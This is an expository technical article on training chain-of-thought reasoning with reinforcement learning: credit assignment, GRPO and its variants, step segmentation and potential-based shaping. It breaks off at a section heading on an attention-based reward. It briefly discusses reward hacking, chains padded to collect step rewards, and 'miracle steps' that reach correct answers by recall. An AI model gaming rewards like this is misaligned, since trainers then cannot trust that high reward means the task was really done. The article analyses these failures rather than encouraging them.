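# Optimising chain-of-thought reasoning in language models: attention rewards and other signals for intermediate steps

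## How a language model writes a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Early in the 2020s, researchers found that models solve many arithmetic and logic problems more often when they write such text first. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to write long chains. The model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The reward is usually one number for the whole response, but a chain can run to thousands of words and mix good steps with bad ones, so that number gives little information about which steps to encourage.

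Researchers have therefore looked for signals for individual steps. One candidate is the model's attention weights, which set how much each piece of text draws on the pieces before it. Others come from trained scorers, completions sampled partway through a chain, or the model's own probabilities. Understanding how a model produces a chain, and what attention does in the process, helps in judging these signals.

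### Tokens and probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are whole words, word fragments, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) write this next-token distribution as $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$ in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens so far and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Software around the model picks one token from the distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This loop, called autoregressive generation, stops when the model produces a special end marker or the sequence reaches a length limit.

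The probability of a response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$ is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A small problem shows what the formula means for reasoning. Pens come in boxes of 12. Mia buys 4 boxes, gives away 9 pens and shares the rest equally among 3 friends. How many pens does each friend get? A model might write: "4 boxes of 12 make 48 pens. Giving away 9 leaves 39. Shared among 3 friends, that is 13 each." It then states the final answer, 13.

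The product over tokens can be grouped into a product over these three sentences. If the model gives the first sentence a probability of 0.95, the second 0.98 given the first, and the third 0.97 given the first two, the whole chain has a probability of 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.90. Real values would be lower, because many other wordings are possible. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses a product of this kind and also assumes that each step depends only on the step just before it. This assumption makes the proofs tractable, but it would fail even in the pens example, where the second sentence depends on both the 48 from the first sentence and the 9 from the question.

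Each sentence the model writes becomes input to the next. If it samples 46 instead of 48, it cannot go back and revise the number, and can correct the mistake only by writing more text, such as "wait, 4 × 12 is 48". Otherwise, it will probably subtract 9 from 46 in the next sentence and get 37, which is not divisible by 3. The subtraction is correct, but the result is wrong because of the earlier mistake. Anyone rewarding or penalising single steps has to decide how to score that second sentence. This is a small example of credit assignment, the reinforcement learning problem of working out which parts of a chain caused its success or failure.

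### Two meanings of "decoding policy"

The phrase "decoding policy" has two senses. In reinforcement learning, it means the next-token distribution, which training changes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard notation for this policy, $\pi_\theta$. Engineers who run a finished model often use the phrase for the procedure that picks a token from the distribution, but "sampling rule" is a clearer name for that. From here on, "decoding policy" means only the next-token distribution.

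Two numbers, temperature and top-p, usually set the sampling rule. Temperature divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A value below 1 favours the most likely tokens, and a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. At the limit of 0, sampling always selects the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Top-p restricts the choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Users of current reasoning models cannot always set these numbers. Among the models in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Kimi-K3 has a fixed temperature of 1.0 and a fixed top-p of 0.95, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's temperature setting has no effect in thinking mode.

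In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of the sampling rule from that of the decoding policy. They trained small models from scratch to compute the parity of 50 bits, which is the product of 50 values that are each +1 or −1. A quarter of the training sequences contained every running product before the answer, and the rest contained only the answer. After this first stage, greedy decoding produced only the short form, and accuracy stayed at about 50%, or chance. Changing only the sampling rule, to temperature 1, made the same models write the long form about a quarter of the time. They were right when they did, so overall accuracy was 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%. Reinforcement learning then changed the decoding policy, and greedy decoding produced the long form and reached 100% accuracy.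 Other methods leave the policy unchanged and adjust the sampling rule in the middle of a chain.

### Attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that update one vector per token position. In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. For attention, the layer computes three vectors from the current vector at each position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. In the version that Li and colleagues analyse, the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

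$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m=1}^{i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

and position $i$ receives the sum of the values $v_j$, each multiplied by its weight $a_{ij}$. (Working models also rescale the products $q_i \cdot k_j$ first.) Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights of one position add up to 1. The sum in the denominator stops at $i$, so a position can draw on itself and on earlier text but never on later text.

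In an invented example, when the model is about to write 39, one attention head might put a weight of 0.5 on the token 48, 0.3 on the 9 in the question, and 0.2 on all the other tokens combined. Each layer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. A model with 40 layers of 32 heads has 1,280 such sets of weights at every position, so "the model's attention" is not a single quantity. Anyone who turns attention into a score must first choose heads and layers or average over them.

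In a simple enough setting, researchers can prove that attention learns to fetch the right earlier results. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studied a one-layer transformer that applies a list of instructions to a starting state and writes down the state after each one. After training, the attention from the latest written state concentrated on that state itself and the next instruction in the prompt. In the pens example, those would be "48" and "gives away 9". On some tasks, part of the attention went to irrelevant entries instead, and on those tasks the model could not solve problems much longer than the ones it had trained on. The setting is far simpler than a working language model and uses a synthetic language with no encoding of word order.

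Recent models also depart from the textbook formula. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek (2026) describes two changes in its report on DeepSeek-V4. The first is the attention sink, a learned extra term in the denominator that lets a head's weights add up to less than 1, even to nearly 0. The second is that the model compresses the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry. Some layers attend only to the compressed entries that score highest for the current position and to a short window of recent uncompressed tokens. A weight on a compressed entry applies to the token 48 and its neighbours together, and text outside both the selected entries and the window gets no weight in that layer. A score that requires one weight per earlier token must therefore be adapted for such a model.

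### One attention for everything, or two

The original transformer of 2017, built for translation, had an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the prompt, and each position can attend to positions before and after it. The decoder writes the response using two separate attention operations, self-attention over the response so far and cross-attention to the encoder's output. The weights in each operation sum to 1. If the decoder is about to write 39 and gives the words "gives away 9" a cross-attention weight of 0.7, those words receive 70% of the attention paid to the prompt, but the weight can't be used to compare attention to the prompt with attention to the 48 in the chain.

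Most current language models have only a decoder, which processes the prompt and the reasoning as one sequence with the same self-attention. In each attention head, the weight on the prompt and the weight on the model's own earlier steps add up to 1, so one can rise only when the other falls. If a head spread its weight evenly, a 100-token prompt would receive about 1.2% of it after a chain of 8,450 tokens. Real heads spread their weight very unevenly, but the prompt's total still depends partly on how much the model has written since.

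A model's label does not always show whether it is an encoder-decoder or a decoder-only model. In its later report on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) describes a "causal encoder-decoder" of 40 layers. The first 20 are the encoder and the last 20 the decoder, and for attention over the full context the decoder layers compute their keys and values from the encoder's final output. Both halves still process a single sequence in which each position attends only to earlier text, so the prompt has no separate attention mechanism. The design saves computation on long inputs.

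### Why writing steps helps

Each time a language model produces a token, it passes information through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many operations in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many operations the model can do one after another. Writing tokens lets the model exceed this limit over several passes, because each token is fed back into the first layer and the next pass can start from it. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero.

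A theorem about Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, describes what a chain of thought lets a transformer compute. The transformer has a constant number of layers and stores each number in a constant number of bits, while the size of its vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length $n$. If it may write $T(n)$ tokens before answering, for any polynomial $T$, it can compute whatever a circuit of $T(n)$ gates can. The construction uses one token per gate. Attention fetches the gate's two inputs from the prompt or from tokens already written, the feed-forward network computes the gate, and the model writes the result. Without a chain, a transformer of the same depth and precision can compute only what constant-depth circuits of such gates can, even with much larger vectors, and those circuits cannot determine the parity of a long string of bits. A chain of only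 logarithmic length does not remove this limit.

The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. It allows a different network for every input length, with the circuit written into the model's position encodings, and each of its "steps" is a single token. The same paper contains some evidence on learning. Small transformers composed long sequences of permutations well when they wrote the partial results. Without a chain, their accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate of random guessing among five options.

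Written steps also act as storage. Once the model has written an intermediate result, such as 48, every later position can retrieve it through attention instead of recomputing it. To measure how much models depend on these written steps, He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to multiply up to 128 elements of a mathematical group with 60 members, writing the running product after each element. Accuracy was 1.000 at every length. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, accuracy fell to between 0.015 and 0.019, about what random guessing among 60 answers would give. Models that wrote only every second running product, or fewer, never did better than guessing.

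On ordinary mathematics the effect is smaller but still large. He and colleagues let four open reasoning models finish their chains, edited the chains, and then made the models answer immediately. Erasing the chain lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, and by 82 points for the largest model on a 2024 high-school olympiad qualifier. The models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500 without a chain, and a large model can surely solve a three-operation problem like the one about pens in a single pass. The pens problem is used here because it is easy to check.

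The same experiments suggest that measuring a step's importance only from the answer's position could miss steps the model needed to reach the answer. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045, while shuffling its tokens hurt accuracy as much as erasing the chain. This is probably because the final answer needs only the sentence that already states it. The order of the steps mattered while the model was writing them, since it could not reach 39 before 48, but little trace of that dependence remains when the model answers.

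### From prompts to trained reasoning

The first demonstrations of chain-of-thought reasoning came from models that produced steps only because their training examples or prompt contained them. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes two. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and it got 20.6% right with intermediate steps and 5.2% without. Nye and colleagues let a model evaluate polynomials on a written "scratchpad", which raised its accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1%.

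In 2022, researchers found that prompting was enough to make a model write a chain of thought. Wei and colleagues put a few worked solutions before the question, and the model imitated their form. Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples and added the instruction "let's think step by step". Both approaches raised accuracy on reasoning problems with no further training. Li and colleagues highlight two odd findings from that period. Examples with incorrect steps still helped, and when Wei's team had the model write a row of dots as long as a solution, it did no better than when it answered directly. So neither extra tokens alone nor correct information in the examples explains the improvement. The benefit seems to come from intermediate results that the model computes and writes itself, as the circuit argument predicts.

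By 2026, models learn to write a chain of thought in training. DeepSeek's recipe for V4 is typical of published practice. DeepSeek first fine-tunes a separate copy of the model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, on high-quality examples. It then applies reinforcement learning to each copy. Finally, it trains one model to match the outputs of all the specialised copies on text that this final model generates. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek kept the recipe and focused on adding tasks and improving the data. In mathematics and code, the reward can come from an automatic check against a known answer or a set of tests. Yang and colleagues see such verifiable rewards as the foundation of recent progress.

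Reinforcement learning tends to make chains longer, and the parity experiment offers one explanation. The model was correct far more often when it happened to write the long form. Rewarding correct answers therefore added more long responses to the training, and typical length grew from 1 token to 50, although the reward did not depend on length. Tsilivis and colleagues assume that the original training data already contain some correct long solutions. This is plausible for text from the internet, but it does not explain how a model learns a kind of reasoning that is absent from its training data.

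Chains now run to thousands of tokens on hard problems. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), the reasoning version of Grok-4.20 averaged 8,450 tokens per response on the 2025 olympiad qualifier and got 96.4% right, while the non-reasoning version averaged 2,008 tokens and got 10.0% right. On the easier MATH-500, the reasoning version averaged 2,208 tokens. If we guess 20 tokens per sentence, an 8,450-token response has about 400 sentences, all sharing a single reward.

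When models work with tools, the share of reasoning in their output varies widely. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) found shares from 11% to 64% across 23 models on 50 tasks, with no clear link to success. Thinking made up 12% of the output of one leading model and 63% of another's, yet their rewards differed by only 0.02. Two Claude models in the comparison returned no thinking text, so outsiders cannot study signals for their intermediate steps.

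### Where one step ends and the next begins

A step signal is a number attached to one step, so it requires a rule for where steps begin and end. *TRACES* (2026) notes in a review of current practice that the field has no agreed definition of a step. The most common method splits the text at blank lines, since many models put them between thoughts. Other methods split at every sentence, or at words such as "wait" and "therefore". *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits after a fixed number of tokens and moves each split to the next line break. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) prompts the model to mark its own steps with tags.

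These rules can give different results even for the pens problem. Suppose a model writes its solution in three short paragraphs. The first is "Mia buys 4 boxes of 12." The second is "4 × 12 = 48. She gives away 9." The third is "48 − 9 = 39, and 39 ÷ 3 = 13."

| Rule for cutting | Number of steps | What a single score would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Every sentence | 4 | Two steps hold no calculation, and the last holds two |
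| Blank lines | 3 | A restated fact; a multiplication and a new fact; a subtraction and a division |
| Fixed number of tokens | Depends on the number | Possibly half an equation, if the cut falls after "48 −" |
| One operation per step | 3 | One calculation each, ending in 48, 39 and 13 |

If the model had written 48 − 9 = 41, a low score under the blank-line rule would apply to both the division and the faulty subtraction. *StepWiser* (2025) describes a related fault, where a blank line separates an explanation from its equation and neither makes sense alone. Its remedy is to have a language model cut sample chains into complete logical units, following written criteria, and then to train the reasoning model on those chains so that it marks such units as it writes. This produces fewer steps per chain, which saves money because labelling each step for quality is expensive. *A Survey of Process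 Reward Models* (2025) reports that trained step scorers sometimes penalise valid reasoning because the chain was cut at an awkward place, and describes the problem as worst in program code.

Credit is hard to assign when steps are very small. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) argues that the credit for a single token is small, hard to estimate, and dependent on how the vocabulary happens to split the text. Suppose a step raises the chance of reaching the right answer from 0.70 to 0.85. The credit for the whole step is 0.15, whether the vocabulary splits it into five tokens or eight, but the credit for each token depends on the split.

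Steps can also be too large. He et al. point out that a scorer reading a chain in one pass has the same depth limit as any other single pass. It can check a step that takes only a short computation to derive from the question and a few earlier steps. If a step hides a long serial calculation, the scorer could verify it only by redoing that calculation.

Few studies directly compare ways of dividing a chain of thought into steps. *SmartThinker* (2025), which rewards steps separated by blank lines, lists not testing other step sizes as a limitation. Better division alone may not be enough to make step rewards useful. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) divided chains by sentence, by line break and by explicit tags, and combined these with several kinds of step reward, but nothing it tried gave a useful training signal at any of three model sizes. Rewards that looked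 plausible suited only one kind of task, and a description of a good step that worked for linear algebra did not carry over to logical inference.

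## Rewarding only the final answer

The simplest way to train on chains of thought is with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so the chains don't need to be divided into steps. The trainer samples several chains for the same question, checks their final answers, and adjusts the model to make the tokens of correct chains more likely and those of wrong chains less likely. Outcome rewards have produced strong results, so any signal for intermediate steps has to be compared with them.

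### The policy gradient

Let $R(x, y)$ be the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training tries to raise the average reward $J(\theta)$ over the prompts and the responses that the model samples. The trainer cannot differentiate the answer check, but it can differentiate the probability of each response. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, its logarithm is a sum over them. Let $\ell_t$ be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to token $t$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens. Then

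$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x, y) \left( \nabla_\theta \ell_1 + \nabla_\theta \ell_2 + \dots + \nabla_\theta \ell_T \right) \right]$$

Each term in the sum is the direction in which to move the parameters to make one token more likely, and the same reward multiplies every term. *ARCA* (2026) describes this estimator, known as REINFORCE, and the usual refinement of subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward on that question. The difference, called the advantage, is positive for responses that score above the baseline and negative for those that score below it. Subtracting a baseline makes the estimate less noisy. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together.

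### PPO and GRPO

Sampling long chains is expensive, so trainers often take several updates from one batch. After the first update, the model differs from the one that wrote the chains. The method in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), called PPO, limits how far the updates can go. It computes the ratio $\rho_t$ of each token's probability under the current model to its probability under the old one, and maximises

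$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\left( \rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t \right) \right]$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$ and the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, take a token to which the old model gave a probability of 0.50. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops growing once the probability reaches 0.60. If its advantage is negative, the objective stops growing at 0.40. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. A token with a negative advantage whose probability has risen to 0.75 still gets the full push downwards.

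PPO can give different tokens different advantages, because it usually trains a second network, the value model, to predict the eventual reward from each point in a response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped this network for two reasons. It is about as large as the model in training, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward. The replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of $G$ responses to each question and compares them with one another:

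$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Every token of response $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$. GRPO then averages PPO's clipped terms over the tokens of each response and over the group, and subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

### Eight chains, two correct

Suppose a small model attempts the pens problem eight times and answers correctly twice. The mean reward is 0.25. With $k$ correct answers in $G$ attempts, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which is about 0.433 here. Each token of a correct chain gets 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each token of a wrong chain gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58.

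One correct chain contains a detour about whether Mia counts as one of the friends. The other contains two mistakes that cancel, first 4 × 12 = 46 and then 46 − 9 = 39. The tokens in the detour and both mistakes get +1.73. One wrong chain multiplies correctly, then writes 48 − 9 = 41 and answers 14. The tokens in its correct multiplication get −0.58.

Some of this misplaced credit cancels within the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that, leaving clipping and length aside, GRPO's update for a question is

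$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the correct and the wrong chains. If all eight chains opened with the same sentence, its tokens would receive two pushes of 1.73 and six of −0.58, which add up to zero. Only the differences between chains count. In long chains, though, almost everything differs, including harmless choices of wording.

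More samples also help. Suppose half of the model's chains begin with the correct product, 48, and 40% of those succeed, against 10% of the rest. Before division by the standard deviation, a correct first sentence receives +0.15 on average. Averaged over many chains, the method therefore credits the correct step, but any one chain contributes either +0.75 or −0.25, so estimating the average with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 100 chains that begin with 48.

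*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, defines what an ideal step signal would measure. The credit of a step is the expected final reward after that step minus the expected final reward after a reference alternative, with the same text before it and the same model continuing afterwards. Credit therefore depends on the choice of alternative and continuing model. Zhang calls giving every token in a chain the same advantage a crude approximation that still works on shorter chains. Chains range from about 500 tokens on grade-school problems to more than 30,000 on hard competition mathematics.

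### Compounding errors and groups without contrast

If a solution takes twenty steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all twenty are right is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. A failed chain has on average 1.6 wrong steps and 18.4 right ones, and all of them get the same negative advantage. At sixty steps, the success rate falls to 4.6%. The calculation underestimates the success rate of models that correct their own mistakes, but it shows why long problems are difficult for this method.

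Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, got information about steps from the answer check alone. They started the model near the end of a known correct solution, so a failure could come only from the last few steps. As training went on, they moved the starting point back towards the question. Mixing these starting points gave a 7-billion-parameter model an average accuracy of 65.6% on eight reasoning tasks, compared with 61.5% for ordinary outcome rewards. The method needs a correct written solution to every training question.

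Low success rates also leave GRPO with nothing to compare. When all eight chains are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. A chain that went wrong at step 59 then counts for no more than one that went wrong at step 2. The same happens when all eight chains are right. If each chain succeeds with probability $p$, a group has no contrast with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

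With groups of eight, the answers are all right or all wrong in about 3% of groups at the twenty-step success rate of 36%, and in 69% at the sixty-step rate of 4.6%. Bay and Yearick put the overall share of such groups at 44% on one large set of problems. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards them and samples extra questions to keep the batches full, but the hardest questions still contribute little. Bay and Yearick calculate that a question the model solves half the time needs 11 samples to give 95% of the update a very large group would give, and a question it solves 5% of the time needs 69.

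Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a bias and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves the division out. A question with one correct answer in eight gets 66% of the weight of one with half its answers correct if the division is kept, and 44% if it is removed. The extra weight may also be useful. In a controlled simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO raised success on the hardest questions, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

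### Length, noise and bias

The policy gradient sums one term per token, so a longer chain adds more random terms. He, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *VL Norm* that the variance of a response's gradient grows in proportion to its length. This assumes that every token contributes about the same variance and that their contributions are unrelated. To test the claim, they had a 7-billion-parameter model answer one mathematics question 128 times and measured how far each response's gradient was from the average. In the last layer's attention weights, the squared distance rose roughly in line with length. By this rule, an 8,450-token chain has about 17 times the gradient variance of a 500-token chain, and would need about 17 times as many samples to average the noise down to the same level.

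GRPO reduces the noise by dividing each response's contribution by its number of tokens, but this introduces a bias. In the pens example, each token of a wrong chain of 200 tokens gets a push of −0.58/200, or −0.0029. In a wrong chain of 2,000 tokens, the push is −0.00029. Long wrong chains are therefore penalised less per token than short ones, while short correct chains are rewarded more per token than long ones. Liu and colleagues argue that this bias causes part of the growth in response length during training, which many researchers had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model's incorrect responses under GRPO's averaging tended to be clearly longer than its correct ones. Hard questions also lead to both long chains and wrong answers, so the gap alone does not prove that the division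 caused it.

Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, and DAPO by the total number of tokens in the group. Both remove GRPO's lighter penalty on a single long wrong chain, but He, Luo and colleagues calculate that both give noisier updates, relative to the size of the updates, than GRPO does. Their own rule weights responses by inverse length and then rescales the weights to a fixed total. On a number puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO plus this rule reached in 375 steps the accuracy that DAPO alone reached in 1,000. Their proof that the rule is unbiased treats lengths as fixed in advance, but lengths depend on what the model writes. If wrong chains run longer, the rule still softens the penalty on them.

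### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

Models often reach correct answers through faulty reasoning, as in the chain with two cancelling mistakes. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used a 32-billion-parameter model to check the reasoning behind correct answers from three other models, and it flagged 20% to 40% as faulty. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers that came from faulty reasoning stayed near 30%. When they gave faulty chains the same reward as wrong answers, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up clearly better. Rewarding a guess or a skipped step helps early in training, when that may be the only way a model reaches a correct answer, but later the same reward reinforces faulty reasoning.

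Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had people read such chains from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on outcome rewards, and sorted the faults into six kinds. The most common was applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$. Four others were generalising from a few cases, assuming something unproven that happens to hold, lucky arithmetic, and errors that do not affect the answer. The sixth was the "miracle step", where the correct result appears after reasoning that does not lead to it.

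Many miracle steps probably occur because the model has memorised the answer. When the researchers made the model answer with no reasoning at all, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other faults. Checking only the final answer rewards a recalled answer as much as a derived one. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem on the 2024 AIME, an American olympiad qualifier, the model reached a correct answer through sound reasoning on only 26.7% of the problems. Its ordinary score, which ignores the reasoning, was 31.2 percentage points higher.

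Larger models of 2025 made such errors less often. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions on which the small model had reached the right answer only through faulty reasoning. GPT-5 used faulty reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini in 12 of its 25. Because the questions were chosen to provoke such errors, these rates are weak evidence of how often the errors occur in ordinary use.

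### Loss of variety

Outcome rewards can also make a model forget correct methods that it rarely uses. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is Not Always Correct*, illustrate this with the question of whether 3.9 is greater than 3.11. One method compares the digits from left to right, and another subtracts one number from the other. Both can give the right answer here, but only explicit calculation settles whether 0.8 + 3.1 is greater than 2.11 + 1.0. If the model already prefers the first method, that method receives most of the rewards and becomes even more likely. The second becomes less likely, since the probabilities of all methods add up to 1.

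Bu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of reasoning, REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO all push the probability of rare correct chains towards zero unless there is a penalty for moving away from the original model. The model then can't solve questions that only those chains can solve. Adding the penalty helps to preserve the rare chains, as does leaving out easy questions. The proof treats a chain as a walk through a small set of states and assumes exact average gradients, and they do not claim that it carries over directly to large models. Some researchers use the penalty, but Liu and colleagues left it out, partly to save memory.

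### How far outcome rewards have gone

Despite these faults, rewarding only the final answer works very well. In the best-known demonstration, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used GRPO to train a base model with 671 billion parameters, skipping the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. The reward gave equal weight to whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were inside the right tags. DeepSeek didn't use learned reward models because it had found that they were open to reward hacking and took a lot of resources to retrain.

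DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 32 questions per step and sampled 16 chains for each, which came to about 5.3 million chains over 10,400 steps. This volume compensated for how little information each reward carried. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 answers. Accuracy and response length both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens. The drift penalty was weak, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the drift without tying the model to its starting point.

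R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned on a few thousand readable examples, and the AIME score at that stage was only 59.0%. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language, raised it to 74.0%, and after further stages R1 scored 79.8%. That is less than two points above R1-Zero, so outcome rewards could produce most of the gain in mathematics without any examples of good steps.

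Outcome rewards also bring gains with less compute. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs and reached 43.3% on AIME 2024. Their tests of base models suggest that outcome rewards partly strengthen behaviour the models already have. The base model behind R1-Zero wrote "wait" and "Aha" and went back over its work before any reinforcement learning. A base model that never samples a correct chain has no success to learn from.

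Giving partial credit for intermediate steps does not always work better than rewarding only the final answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) describes training a model to recover from reasoning chains that begin with a deliberate error. The researchers first had a language model award partial credit for early steps, but dropped this because rewarding only the final answer worked better. They trained for only 150 steps with four samples per update, so this is weak evidence about partial credit in general.

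In 2026, Bay and Yearick still describe GRPO as the workhorse of this kind of training. The main limit on such training is the supply of tasks whose answers a program can check. Yang and colleagues note that creative writing, open-ended questions and complex tasks with tools may have several good outcomes, and that the learned judges used for these tasks measure only a proxy for the real goal.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

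Adding rewards for intermediate steps could ease several of these difficulties, but it could also teach the model to collect step rewards instead of solving the problem. Potential-based shaping adds step rewards without changing which policy is best, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 for reinforcement learning in general.

The trainer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each partial chain $s$, such as an estimate of the chance that the model will reach the right answer from there. The reward for step $t$ is the change in potential, $\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$, where $s_0$ is the question alone and $s_t$ includes the first $t$ steps. Over a chain of $n$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

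$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left[ \Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1}) \right] = \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If every finished chain has potential 0, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the question. The total reward of every chain for that question therefore changes by the same amount, so the chains' ranking stays the same.

In the pens problem, suppose the chance of success is 0.70 at the start, 0.85 after the correct multiplication, 0.95 after the correct subtraction, and 0.05 after the mistake 48 − 9 = 41. The last row of steps includes the outcome reward.

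| Step | Correct chain | Chain with 48 − 9 = 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.85 − 0.70 = +0.15 | 0.85 − 0.70 = +0.15 |
| Subtraction | 0.95 − 0.85 = +0.10 | 0.05 − 0.85 = −0.80 |
| Division and answer | 1 + 0 − 0.95 = +0.05 | 0 + 0 − 0.05 = −0.05 |
| Total | +0.30 | −0.70 |

The totals differ by 1, as they do with the outcome reward alone, but now the faulty subtraction gets most of the blame and the correct multiplication keeps its credit. If the trainer instead added 0.1 for every step that looked right, a correct chain of three such steps would score 1.3 and a wrong chain padded with fourteen of them would score 1.4, making the wrong chain the better choice for the model.

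The guarantee holds even for a badly estimated potential, provided that training credits each step with all the rewards that follow it. These add up to $R - \Phi(s_{t-1})$, so the potential acts as a baseline that varies along the chain, and a good estimate reduces noise. If training credits each step only with its own change in potential, the potential after the step does not cancel, and errors in the estimate can push the model towards steps that only look promising. An intermediate reward that is not a change in potential may still help in practice, but it can change which chains are best, so the trainer has to check that it does not favour wrong chains.

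## Scoring a response by its attention, and why the score does not fit a chain of steps

An outcome reward needs an answer that a program can check, and a preference-trained reward model needs human preferences. In *A Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kiruluta, Lemos and Burity (2025) proposed a reward that needs neither. Their method, Cross-Attention-Guided Self-Reinforcement (CAGSR), scores a response using the attention weights that the model computed while writing it. They assume that a good response draws on the important words of the prompt and that its attention is concentrated on a few tokens at a time. They tested the score on short responses to single prompts, and it is poorly suited to a chain of thought.

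### The CAGSR reward

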